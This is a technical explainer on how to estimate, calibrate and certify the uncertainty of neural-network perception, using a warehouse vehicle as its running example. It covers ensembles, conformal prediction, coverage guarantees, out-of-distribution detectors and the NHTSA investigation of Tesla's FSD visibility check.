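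One experiment used ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers confidently mislabel them. QUAM gave an unfamiliar photograph a higher uncertainty than a familiar one in 75.3 percent of random pairs, compared with 70.9 percent for an ensemble and 68.0 percent for dropout sampling. In ranking the deployed network's errors above its correct answers, QUAM scored 90.4 percent, the network's own entropy 86.7 percent and the ensemble 78.0 percent. The comparison puts ensembles at a slight disadvantage, because this one consisted of ready-made networks of different sizes and the score used only the epistemic part of its uncertainty. Still, an epistemic estimate that takes a lot of computation can be worse at finding errors than the network's own entropy, which takes no extra computation.

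QUAM runs a new search for every input and needs the training data to do so. Even with the search restricted to the last layer, as in this experiment, it suits decisions that don't have to be made immediately.

### Estimating reliability from outside

To build an uncertainty wrapper of the kind in DIN SPEC 92005, the developers list conditions that might affect the network, such as light level and dirt on the lens, and record them for a set of labelled test cases. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, then sorts the cases into groups with different error rates. In operation, the product measures the conditions, finds the matching group and outputs a cautious upper bound on that group's error rate. A second part of the wrapper estimates whether the product has left its intended domain.

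Suppose the tree separates 3,000 encounters in bright aisles, where three people were missed, from 300 in dim loading bays, where 24 were missed. The observed rates are 0.1 and 8 percent, and the wrapper outputs their 95 percent upper bounds, about 0.26 and 11 percent. An engineer can read the whole tree, and the calculation takes almost no time. But every person in a bright aisle gets the same 0.26 percent, kneeling or standing, unless the vehicle can measure posture independently. The tree also has hard boundaries, so a tiny change in light can cause a large jump in the estimate. Fraunhofer IESE has studied ways to smooth these boundaries and developed a version of the wrapper for time series.

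### From requirements to a method

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) proposes five steps for selecting and testing an uncertainty method: collecting the requirements, turning them into acceptance criteria, choosing a method, planning the tests and running them. The paper is by researchers from two Fraunhofer centres, Volkswagen and the University of Bonn. Their process is more disciplined than picking the method the developers already know, which a manufacturer with all these options will be tempted to do.

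The first step includes defining what the estimate is for and which inputs it must work on. The estimate must usually work on more inputs than the network itself, because it has to remain useful after the network starts to fail. The choice of method also depends on access to the network. A manufacturer that buys a finished detector without access to its weights cannot use Laplace or dropout sampling, and must use methods that need only the detector's inputs and outputs.

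Sicking and colleagues sort the requirements into ten categories. Three concern the quality of the estimates: whether they match the errors on average, whether they match for particular kinds of input, and whether they are good enough for the decision that depends on them. Two cover the scientific support for the method and its ability to separate types of uncertainty. Four are technical and cover the method's simplicity, its computing overhead, its use with large networks and its effect on accuracy. The last covers requirements specific to the product.

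Each measurable requirement then becomes a criterion that specifies the data it applies to, a measure and a threshold. For the warehouse vehicle, the data could be encounters with a person partly hidden by a rack. If the network misses one such person in 50, and the vehicle may miss at most one in 500 with low uncertainty, the uncertainty estimate must flag at least 90 percent of the misses. Sicking and colleagues advise checking whether a component could meet the criteria while defeating their purpose. A component could do this here by flagging every picture, so the manufacturer also needs a limit on false alarms.

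The third step compares the criteria with the known properties of each method. Having the network output a variance takes almost no time but can reduce accuracy, because the network has to learn both the prediction and its variance. Ensembles tend to improve accuracy but need more storage. This step gives no formula for weighing one property against another, so the comparison is a matter of judgement.

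Testing then looks for structural weaknesses at four levels:

- Technical tests check basics such as invalid inputs, random seeds and the longest processing times.
- Global tests measure average quality inside and outside the network's own domain.
- Subset tests look at the worst estimates, at critical scenes chosen by experts, and at what happens as one property, such as distance, gradually changes. They can also use algorithms that search for inputs with bad estimates.
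- Complementary tests cover whatever remains, such as whether the estimates are equally good for different groups of people.

After a failed test, the developers may go back and choose another method, but the framework also allows them to revise the tests. Revising them is reasonable when two similar tests conflict, but it is dangerous if the manufacturer does it only because it dislikes the result. Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some test cases from the developers. A certifier should also ask for a record of every test that changed after a failure.

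Much of what the framework lacked in 2022 has since become available. QUAM appeared in 2023, and the DIN specification of January 2024 added a common vocabulary and a classification of the sources of uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues had complained that open software for uncertainty estimation offered little support for complex networks and specialised tasks. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library that covers classification, regression and the labelling of every pixel in an image. It also uses the library to compare methods on several kinds of data, which makes the third step less dependent on the reputation of each method.

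### What changes with the data

Tables usually have few columns and allow small networks, so five networks need little compute, and an exact Gaussian process is practical with up to a few thousand rows. The main risk is losing accuracy. Lafage and colleagues tested several methods on two small tables, and the ranking depended on the table and the measure. For predicting the strength of concrete, a plain network with no uncertainty estimate had a root-mean-square error of 5.28. Adding a predicted variance raised the error to 5.69, and an ensemble of five such networks lowered it only to 5.67. On Boston house prices, the same kind of ensemble had a lower error than the plain network (2.04 compared with 2.23), but its predicted quantiles fitted the data less well than those of a single network with a variance.

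In time series, each value depends on earlier ones, and products often smooth their estimates over time. Sicking and colleagues warn that this smoothing can limit how fast the uncertainty rises after a sudden change. Lafage and colleagues' results also show that some methods can waste a lot of computing. On a set of recordings of cricket umpires' hand signals, a single network needed 3.71 billion operations per prediction and a four-member packed ensemble needed 3.73 billion. A deep ensemble of four separate networks needed 14.83 billion, and ten dropout passes needed 37.09 billion. When set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar recordings, the packed ensemble raised false alarms on 49 percent of familiar ones, compared with 54 percent for the deep ensemble and 57 percent for the single network. But the packed ensemble's calibration error was nearly three times the single network's, so its probabilities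 would need correction before a product used them.

For images, deep ensembles have the best record, but the gain can be modest. On ImageNet, if up to 5 percent of accepted predictions may be wrong, a single network can accept 64.2 percent of the photographs, an ensemble of three 67.6 percent and the packed ensemble 62.0 percent. In a test that required labelling every pixel in computer-generated driving scenes, one network could accept 96.8 percent of the pixels at the same error limit, four networks 98.5 percent and the packed ensemble 97.0 percent. Dropout sampling with ten passes took ten times as long as the single network and accepted fewer pixels, 94.3 percent. It detected unfamiliar objects slightly better than the single network, but so did the deep ensemble. Most pixels in a street scene do not show people, so a manufacturer needs the same comparison for people alone.

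An object detector draws boxes and labels them, so it needs an uncertainty for each label and for the position and size of each box. Missed people are a harder problem, because a detector that draws no box around a worker also gives no uncertainty for that worker. Sicking and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to label every pixel as well and require high uncertainty in regions where the detector missed something. They also expect uncertainty to rise as more of a person is hidden. With lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, uncertainty should also depend strongly on range. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, a scan line hits a person half a metre wide about 29 times at 5 metres but only 3 times at 50 metres, so a detector with the same uncertainty at both ranges is suspicious. Lafage and colleagues did not test object detectors, so their rankings are weak evidence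 for one.

Experts often disagree about where a tumour ends on a medical scan, so part of the uncertainty is in the labels. Calculating uncertainty separately for each pixel can produce a speckled map that matches no plausible tumour. The probabilistic U-Net, which Sicking and colleagues discuss, samples complete outlines instead, but it needs an extra network branch and repeated sampling. Time is less of a constraint when a doctor reads the result an hour later, so the hospital can run five networks or even a QUAM search. Lafage and colleagues' benchmarks contain no medical scans either, so a device maker has to run its own comparison on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data.

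Text classification resembles image classification, except that developers usually start from a large pretrained model. Lafage and colleagues trained three classifiers from one such model to judge whether film reviews were positive. Together, the three classified 93.0 percent of 872 sentences correctly, compared with 92.6 percent for a single classifier, a difference of about four sentences. They were noticeably better at separating film reviews from other text, scoring 74.8 percent compared with 70.2 percent on the pairwise measure used in the QUAM experiment.

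A language model that writes free text can express one answer in many ways, so entropy over wordings can overstate its uncertainty. Suppose a warehouse operator asks how far the vehicle must stay from a charging station, and the product samples ten answers, each worded differently. Entropy over the wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests complete uncertainty. Semantic entropy estimates uncertainty over meanings instead. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If eight answers mean 2 metres and two mean 5 metres, the entropy over the two groups is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean the same, the entropy is zero.

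Calculating semantic entropy takes ten generated answers and up to 90 checks, if the product compares every pair in both directions. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that semantic entropy reliably detects invented answers, but they caution that it has no guarantee that still holds when the model, prompt or subject changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Prompting the model to state its confidence takes much less computation, but they consider such statements fragile. *UncertaintyZoo* (2025), a toolkit for models that work with computer code, also includes methods that analyse the model's written reasoning. For a safety function, all these methods are better suited to choosing which answers a person should check than to choosing which answers the product can act on.

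### Fifty milliseconds in the warehouse

Each network takes 12 milliseconds to run, so a standard ensemble of five, run one at a time, takes 60 milliseconds and exceeds the vehicle's 50-millisecond limit. The table shows the alternatives, also assuming that one network runs at a time.

| Method | Training | Time per picture | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five networks | 60 ms | Too slow |
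| Ensemble of four | Four networks | 48 ms | Leaves 2 ms for everything else |
| Ensemble of three | Three networks | 36 ms | Fewer chances to disagree |
| Dropout, four passes | One network | 48 ms | Answers too similar |
| Packed ensemble | One modified network | About 12 ms | Sometimes worse than a single network |
| Last-layer Laplace | Short calculation afterwards | Just over 12 ms | Misses what earlier layers discard |
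| Evidential network | One network, special loss | About 12 ms | Scale of evidence hard to set |
| Distance-aware network | One constrained network | Just over 12 ms | Sensitive to design choices |
| QUAM | None | Far over 50 ms | Usable only offline |
| Wrapper | Labelled data with recorded conditions | Just over 12 ms | One estimate per group of pictures |

Five processors could run five networks at once, but they would cost more and use more power. Five networks on one processor would share its capacity, so the manufacturer would have to measure the processing time on the actual hardware. The times for the slowest pictures matter more than the average time.

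Four dropout passes take as long as running four separate networks, so dropout saves only memory on the vehicle. It also requires less training, but the manufacturer trains only once for the whole fleet. Given the results on driving scenes, there is little reason to choose dropout here.

The best starting point is probably the ensemble of three networks with a wrapper. The ensemble responds to the content of the picture, while the wrapper responds to poor light or a dirty lens even when all three networks are confident. Together they leave almost 14 milliseconds for reading the camera and sending the brake command. But the evidence for using three networks comes from ImageNet, and the gain there was small, so the developers should train a distance-aware network too and compare both options on the reserved sites. If the distance-aware network does equally well, it is the better choice because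 it saves up to 24 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels almost 5 centimetres. QUAM could still help offline, for example to analyse the logged stops.

### What an auditor can ask for

The written justification should start with the acceptance criteria, dated before the comparison. It should then list the methods the manufacturer considered and the reason for each rejection, with a measured time for any method called too slow and an explanation for any called too complex. Every file should include a comparison with the plain network, whose output requires no extra computation and is sometimes better. Gillis and Trappenberg also recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation where possible. For the vehicle, that means testing the three networks against one larger network that also takes 36 milliseconds.

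Published rankings can support the choice but cannot replace the manufacturer's own results. Gillis and Trappenberg's ratings have only three main levels and combine studies with different networks and datasets, and some are inferred from how a method works. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour after the data change.

The manufacturer should state in the file, in advance, which results would make it choose another method. For the ensemble, the most serious such result would be errors common to all the networks. Suppose the three networks miss the same 100 people in the test, and all three give high confidence scores in 40 of those cases. The ensemble then flags at most 60 percent of these misses, below the required 90 percent. A fourth network trained on the same data would probably make many of the same errors, so the manufacturer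 should look for a different signal, such as another sensor.

The developers can check for a different failure by photographing a person behind a rack and hiding a little more of the body each time. If the error rate climbs from 1 to 40 percent while the average estimate stays near 2 percent, the method does not respond to the hazard that matters most in these aisles, even if it performs well on average over the whole test set. The developers should also retrain the ensemble with new random starting weights and repeat the comparison. If the ranking of the methods changes, the first result was partly due to chance and the manufacturer has not yet justified its choice.

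## Coverage guarantees from conformal prediction

The usual methods for estimating uncertainty come with no proof that their estimates are right. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn any such estimate into a set of answers with a coverage guarantee, a proved lower bound on how often the set contains the true answer. It needs no retraining and no access to the network's weights, so manufacturers can apply it even to a detector they have bought.

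### The algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developers keep n calibration examples that the network has never seen and choose a target coverage of 1 − α, such as 90 percent. They then follow four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the network's output. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the answer.
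2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for every calibration example, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For each new input, output every answer whose score is at most q.

Suppose the developers of the warehouse vehicle calibrate on 99 pictures of dim loading bays, each from a different occasion. For 90 percent coverage, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.60, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. A picture with a probability of 0.93 for "clear" gets only that label. A picture with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, and the vehicle should brake. With a more accurate network, q might be 0.20. A picture with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then get no label, which is also a reason to brake.

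For a distance estimate, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the output is the estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres, in bright and dark aisles alike. Dividing each error by the network's estimated standard deviation gives wider intervals where that standard deviation is larger. With quantile regression, the score is how far the true value falls outside the predicted range (negative if inside), and the developers move both ends of the range outwards by q.

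### Why it works

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Leaving ties aside, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. Its set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer scores no worse than q, which happens when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. Therefore

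P(set contains the correct answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 examples this is 90/100. Rounding up can raise the coverage above the target, but by less than 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on the quality of the network. Even a useless network achieves 90 percent coverage, but most of its sets contain both labels, so the vehicle hardly moves. The number of examples limits the target, because k cannot exceed n. With 99 examples, the highest possible target is 99 percent. For any higher target, the algorithm has to include every label in every set.

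### One product, one calibration set

The 90 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. A certifier approves a vehicle with one threshold, computed from one set, so the vehicle's actual coverage may be above or below 90 percent.

If the examples are independent, true coverage follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets. For 99 calibration examples and a 90 percent target, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. For 999 examples it is Beta(900, 100), and the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail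 determines how often a calibration set gives coverage well below the target.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues study conformal prediction for aircraft engineering, where data for one region of a structure may be scarce (*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, 2025). They calculate that with 100 calibration examples and a 90 percent target, true coverage is below 90 percent in around 46 percent of calibrations and below 86 percent in around 10 percent. The results of 10,000 simulated calibrations closely followed the Beta distribution.

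Their remedy is to fix a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then choose the smallest rank k for which

P(Beta(k, n + 1 − k) ≥ minimum coverage) ≥ confidence level.

The table applies this to a minimum coverage of 90 percent and a confidence level of 95 percent. The third column gives the coverage that 95 percent of ordinary calibrations reach.

| Calibration examples | Ordinary rank | Coverage reached by 95% of ordinary calibrations | Stricter rank | Average coverage with the stricter rank |
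|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90th | 84.6% | 95th | 95.0% |
| 999 | 900th | 88.4% | 915th | 91.5% |
| 9,999 | 9,000th | 89.5% | 9,049th | 90.5% |

The stricter rank produces larger sets. In simulations by Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues with normally distributed errors, it makes the intervals about a fifth wider with 100 examples, but only slightly wider with 1,000. A certifier should ask for the stricter rank, because it supports a statement about the product under review. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same calculation in reverse to find how many examples a chosen confidence level requires.

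For very high coverage, the rule of three applies again. The warehouse vehicle's limit of one confident miss in 500 requires 99.8 percent coverage, and developers who set q to the worst score still need about 1,500 encounters. Conformal prediction finds the threshold at which the network meets the requirement, however many false alarms that threshold causes, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

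### Who is in the average

The guarantee also averages over inputs, which is why statisticians call it marginal coverage. As with accuracy, a component that always outputs "clear" can therefore reach the target in a mostly empty aisle and miss every person. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simple fix, calibrating each label separately. To make the 90 percent guarantee apply to people, the developers take the 90th smallest score from 99 pictures of people and use it only to decide whether "person ahead" belongs in the set.

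Prediction sets can meet a 90 percent coverage guarantee overall and still be dangerously unreliable for one group. Suppose one worker in ten wears dark clothing, and a vehicle's prediction sets include "person ahead" for 45 percent of those workers and 95 percent of the others. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent, which meets the guarantee, but the vehicle misses more than half of the workers in dark clothing.

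A certifier would prefer conditional coverage, meaning at least 90 percent coverage for every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody can provide this without further assumptions. The impossibility result, which the paper restates from earlier work, concerns numerical predictions such as a distance. It applies when the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data, the number of examples is finite, and no single input has a positive probability of occurring. Any method with conditional coverage then produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, because the calibration data almost certainly do not contain the exact input in question. Without the assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, the data cannot rule out that this input behaves differently.

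Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require overall coverage of 1 − αδ. If the vehicle misses at most 1 percent of all people, it misses at most 10 percent of any group that makes up a tenth of them. They prove that when no single input has positive probability, no method that meets this requirement can achieve a substantially smaller expected interval width.

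Requiring coverage only over groups of similar inputs helps little for images. For example, each group could contain all 100-by-100-pixel thumbnails within some distance of a chosen one. A further theorem then implies that, with fewer than 5,000 examples (including training data), no method whose guarantee assumes only exchangeability can do better than the crude method.

When the groups are named in advance, however, the developers can calibrate separately for each one, and the proof applies within each group. Angelopoulos and Bates assume that the product can identify the group each input belongs to. The vehicle can measure the light level, but it cannot determine the clothing of a worker it has not detected. It can still use the most cautious group threshold for every input, which preserves the guarantee for every group but causes more needless stops.

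This protects only the groups on the list. Adequate coverage of kneeling workers and of workers in dark clothing does not ensure adequate coverage of workers who kneel in dark clothing. Two kinds of clothing, three postures and two light levels make 12 combinations, which require almost 12,000 encounters at 999 each. For workers outside the listed groups, the certifier has to rely on measured coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as essential to measure how far a method with marginal coverage falls short of conditional coverage.

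### Signals and runways

Developers of a detector that draws boxes must also decide whether average coverage includes objects the detector missed. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, tested both options on railway signals. They took 3,414 frames from videos of 41 French railway lines and added a margin around each box, aiming for 90 percent coverage.

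One experiment measured coverage only on signals that the detector had found. Coverage was between 92 and 100 percent for the detectors used as supplied. Among these, YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins, with boxes about 1.35 times as large in each direction, because it drew few boxes and drew them accurately. Another experiment also counted missed signals. Two of the three detectors, including YOLOv5m, then could not reach the target with any margin, because enlarging boxes does not help in a picture without a box. After further training on railway pictures, YOLOv5m did reach the target, but under the strictest criterion its boxes grew by a factor of 26 in each direction, which makes them useless to a driver. An auditor who reads "90 percent coverage" in a detector's safety file should first check whether the figure includes missed objects.

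Andéol and colleagues got smaller boxes from conformal risk control, which replaces the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss between 0 and 1. If a picture shows three people and the component misses one, the loss is 1/3. The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The developers choose the least cautious setting for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration pictures. With 99 pictures and a limit of 10 percent, the losses may add up to at most 9. The expected loss on a new picture is then at most 10 percent. When the loss was the share of a signal's area outside the boxes, the best detector needed boxes only 1.56 times as large in each direction, compared with 9.8 times under the strictest criterion. Whether a train can safely act on a signal with a tenth of its area cut off is a question for the hazard analysis.

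Like ordinary coverage, this bound is an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a method called Learn then Test, which treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests. It can limit quantities that may both rise and fall as the setting changes, such as the share of alarms that are false, and its bound holds for the calibration set actually used, at a stated confidence level.

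*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the boxes that two detectors draw around a runway during landing. Later steps use the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position, so a box that cuts off a corner is a failure even if it overlaps the runway almost perfectly. The target coverage was only 70 percent, and the measured coverage was 73.9 to 77.1 percent, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. The excess comes from a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 30 percent error rate among the four sides of the box.

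Enlarging the boxes is worthwhile because hardly any of the original ones contained the whole runway, but roughly one enlarged box in four still cuts part of it off. Zouzou and colleagues write that such results are a step toward certification. The results demonstrate the method, but at a coverage far too low for a landing system to rely on alone. A higher target would mean larger boxes and less precise corners.

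### Fog, night and new sites

All these guarantees stop holding when new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and nothing in the output reveals the change. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies a camera system that estimates the position and orientation of another spacecraft. Labelled pictures from orbit are not available, so developers must calibrate such a system on computer-generated ones. On real pictures, up to 43.5 percent of the outputs were silent failures, sets that looked normal but excluded the true position.

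Chenni and colleagues then used a second network to make the generated pictures look real. This changes light and texture but should preserve the geometry, so the labels should remain correct. Calibrating on the altered pictures cut silent failures to at most 3.3 percent and raised coverage above the target, for targets of up to 90 percent. This result is strong but empirical. The proof does not cover it, because the altered pictures are still not drawn from the real distribution.

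*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tests a detector meant to miss at most 20 percent of the objects in a picture, on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 percent in fog, and with a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Calibrating each condition separately brought the misses under 20 percent. This produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture in a collection of bad-weather pictures, but 43 to 117 at night, so many that a car braking for each one would be unusable. The method also requires identifying the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators tested in the paper could not detect fog.

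Weighted conformal prediction handles a change in the mix of inputs if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its probability at the new site divided by its probability at the old one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration encounters were in bright aisles and 100 in dim loading bays, and the new site has equal numbers of each. Aisle encounters then get a weight of 0.56 and bay encounters a weight of 5. This weighting restores the guarantee, but the uneven weights make the coverage vary as much as if there had been only 360 examples. The manufacturer must also know the new mix, which is feasible for two types of location but very hard for everything that might differ between two sets of pictures.

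When conditions drift slowly, developers can give recent examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a bound on the damage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ,

where wᵢ is the normalised weight of example i and εᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how far its distribution lies from today's. If every distance is 0.02, a 90 percent target guarantees at least 86 percent. Nobody knows the distances exactly, so a certifier cannot verify the 86. Fast forgetting also wastes data: if each example counts 1 percent less than the next newer one, even an endless record is worth only about 200 examples.

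Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption about the data. The product adjusts its working error rate after every prediction. With a target of 10 percent and a step size of 0.01, it lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points after each miss and raises it by 0.1 after each success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10 percent however the data change. This suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, because the actual demand can be measured a day later. The vehicle gets no such feedback, since, as Taylor and colleagues note, a miss goes undetected at run time. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so misses can still cluster on the first night in a new warehouse. And because the threshold keeps changing, it no longer matches the one that the certifier examined.

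Video breaks exchangeability even when conditions stay the same, because neighbouring frames usually show the same scene. Andéol and colleagues kept their railway frames at least five seconds apart so that the same signal would not keep reappearing. This removes the strongest dependence between frames, but frames from one journey still share weather and camera, and they came from only 41 videos.

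For the vehicle, the unit should again be the encounter. The developers can score each encounter as 1 minus the highest probability of "person ahead" that the network outputs while the vehicle can still stop. If the vehicle brakes whenever the probability of "person ahead" reaches 1 − q, the coverage is the share of encounters in which the signal to brake comes in time. The guarantee then requires only that the encounters be exchangeable, however the pictures within each one depend on each other, so the developers need to sample many sites and shifts.

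### What a certificate could state

Suppose the certifier wants the one-in-500 requirement to hold separately for standing, crouching and kneeling workers. To be 95 percent confident about all three groups at once, the developers can allow each a third of the 5 percent. They then need 2,046 independent encounters per group, and they use the worst score of all as q. The strongest sentence that the certificate could truthfully contain is roughly this:

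"This component's threshold comes from a calibration procedure that used independent encounters, which the manufacturer sampled from the stated application domain. If encounters in use follow the same distribution, the procedure has at least a 95 percent chance of producing a threshold with which the component signals a person in time for the vehicle to stop in at least 99.8 percent of encounters with each group of workers (standing, crouching and kneeling)."

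The 95 percent confidence level applies to the procedure, because the finished product's true coverage is fixed but unknown. The 99.8 percent is an average within each group, so it is not a guarantee for a particular worker under pallet wrap. A vehicle that never moves would also meet the guarantee. If the network's highest probability for one hidden worker in the calibration data was 0.001, the vehicle has to brake whenever "person ahead" reaches 0.001, which could cause many needless stops. The certificate therefore also needs a rate of needless stops, measured on encounters and empty aisles that were not used for calibration.

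## Inputs outside the certified domain

A prediction set doesn't show whether the warehouse vehicle's encounters still follow the certified distribution, so the product needs separate checks on its inputs. Some checks examine one image at a time to determine whether the vehicle should rely on the network. Others compare thousands of recent images with those used for certification to detect gradual change.

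### What counts as outside

Schweighofer and colleagues call an input x out-of-distribution if

p(x) ≤ ε,

where p is the probability density under the certified domain's distribution and ε is a threshold of zero or more. With ε = 0, only inputs that the domain never produces qualify. A higher ε adds inputs that it produces rarely.

Nobody can apply this definition directly to camera pictures, because their density is unknown. Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If every light level between 10 and 1,000 lux is equally likely in a warehouse, the density is constant over that range. If the developers record the logarithm of the light level instead, the density at 10 lux is a hundredth of the density at 1,000 lux, and a threshold could reject only the dark pictures. The manufacturer therefore has to state the scale as well as ε.

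People use "outside the domain" loosely for several conditions that call for different checks.

| Condition | Warehouse example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | A worker kneels under a sheet of pallet wrap | Detector fitted to ordinary pictures |
| Outside the written operating conditions | The vehicle drives through an open door into a covered yard | Position on a site map |
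| Rare but valid input | A worker kneels in a rain cape, once in 10,000 encounters | None; the network should handle it |
| Degraded sensor image | The lens fogs up as the vehicle leaves a cold store | Measurement of sharpness |
| Deliberately altered input | An intruder changes the picture data between camera and network | Protection of the data link |

A yard that the certificate does not cover may look almost exactly like a loading bay, so pictures of it can have a high density. Pictures of a worker in a rain cape have a low density, but the domain definition includes her, so a manufacturer must not remove such pictures from the test set as outliers.

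Deliberate alteration differs from the other conditions because an attacker starts from an ordinary picture and looks for the small change that most increases the network's error. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. People would hardly notice such a change, and a detector of unusual pictures may not flag it either. Schweighofer and colleagues add that alterations made for one network often cause errors in others trained on the same data, and that defences are still weak against attacks designed to defeat them. Their auditors therefore ask separately for an analysis of how an attacker could reach the inputs, a review of possible defences, and a test with current attack algorithms.

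### Monitoring the sensor and the operating conditions

Ordinary software can check most written operating conditions, and engineers can trace each check to a requirement and test it in the usual way. The vehicle can compare its position with a map of the permitted aisles, read a separate light sensor, and reject a picture that arrives late or repeats the last one. To check the lens, the manufacturer could paint black and white stripes on the front edge of the vehicle, where the camera always sees them. If the contrast between the stripes falls below a limit, the lens is dirty or fogged. But the stripes are close to the camera, so a sharp image of them does not rule out smoke or glare further down the aisle.

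The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a visibility check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla added the check, which is meant to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under examination.

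Tesla has since developed an update. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests. By early December the regulator had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, so the defect remains an allegation.

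Any certifier could borrow questions from NHTSA's letter to Tesla. NHTSA asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for the detection threshold, the reasons for any change to it, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Where Tesla reduced needless braking, the company must describe any effect on the detection of real hazards. Tesla must also explain why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the chime.

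The letter also requests the time the system takes to recognise an obscured view and the time it then takes to alert the driver. A monitor that detects every fogged lens can still be too slow. The warehouse vehicle needs 1 metre to stop from its top speed of 2 metres a second. If its lens check takes a second to confirm fog, the vehicle travels 3 metres after the lens fogs up, so it would hit a worker standing 2.5 metres ahead.

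### Four families of detectors

No measurement as simple as the contrast of the stripes can detect unfamiliar content, such as the worker under pallet wrap. Schweighofer and colleagues divide the available detectors into four families, based on classification, density, distance and reconstruction.

Classification methods use the output of a classifier, and the simplest rejects a picture if the highest probability is low. A variant called the energy score uses the classifier's raw scores, before the softmax function converts them to probabilities. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 2.6 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 12.6 and 10, 93 and 7 percent. The logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, however, is 2.7 in the first case and 12.7 in the second. The lower value suggests a less familiar picture.

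Density methods fit a probability model to the training data and reject inputs with a low density under that model. They come closest to the definition, but smooth pictures are easy to predict and can get a higher density than ordinary ones, so a picture taken with a glove over the lens might pass.

Distance methods measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations. If two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a picture that is 2 units from the centre on both has a distance of √(1² + 4²), or 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second feature. Distance methods cannot detect differences that the features don't capture.

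Reconstruction methods use a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then restores it. After training on warehouse pictures, the network should restore an empty aisle well and an unfamiliar object badly. The score is the error in the restored picture. A network with too much capacity may restore the unfamiliar object just as well.

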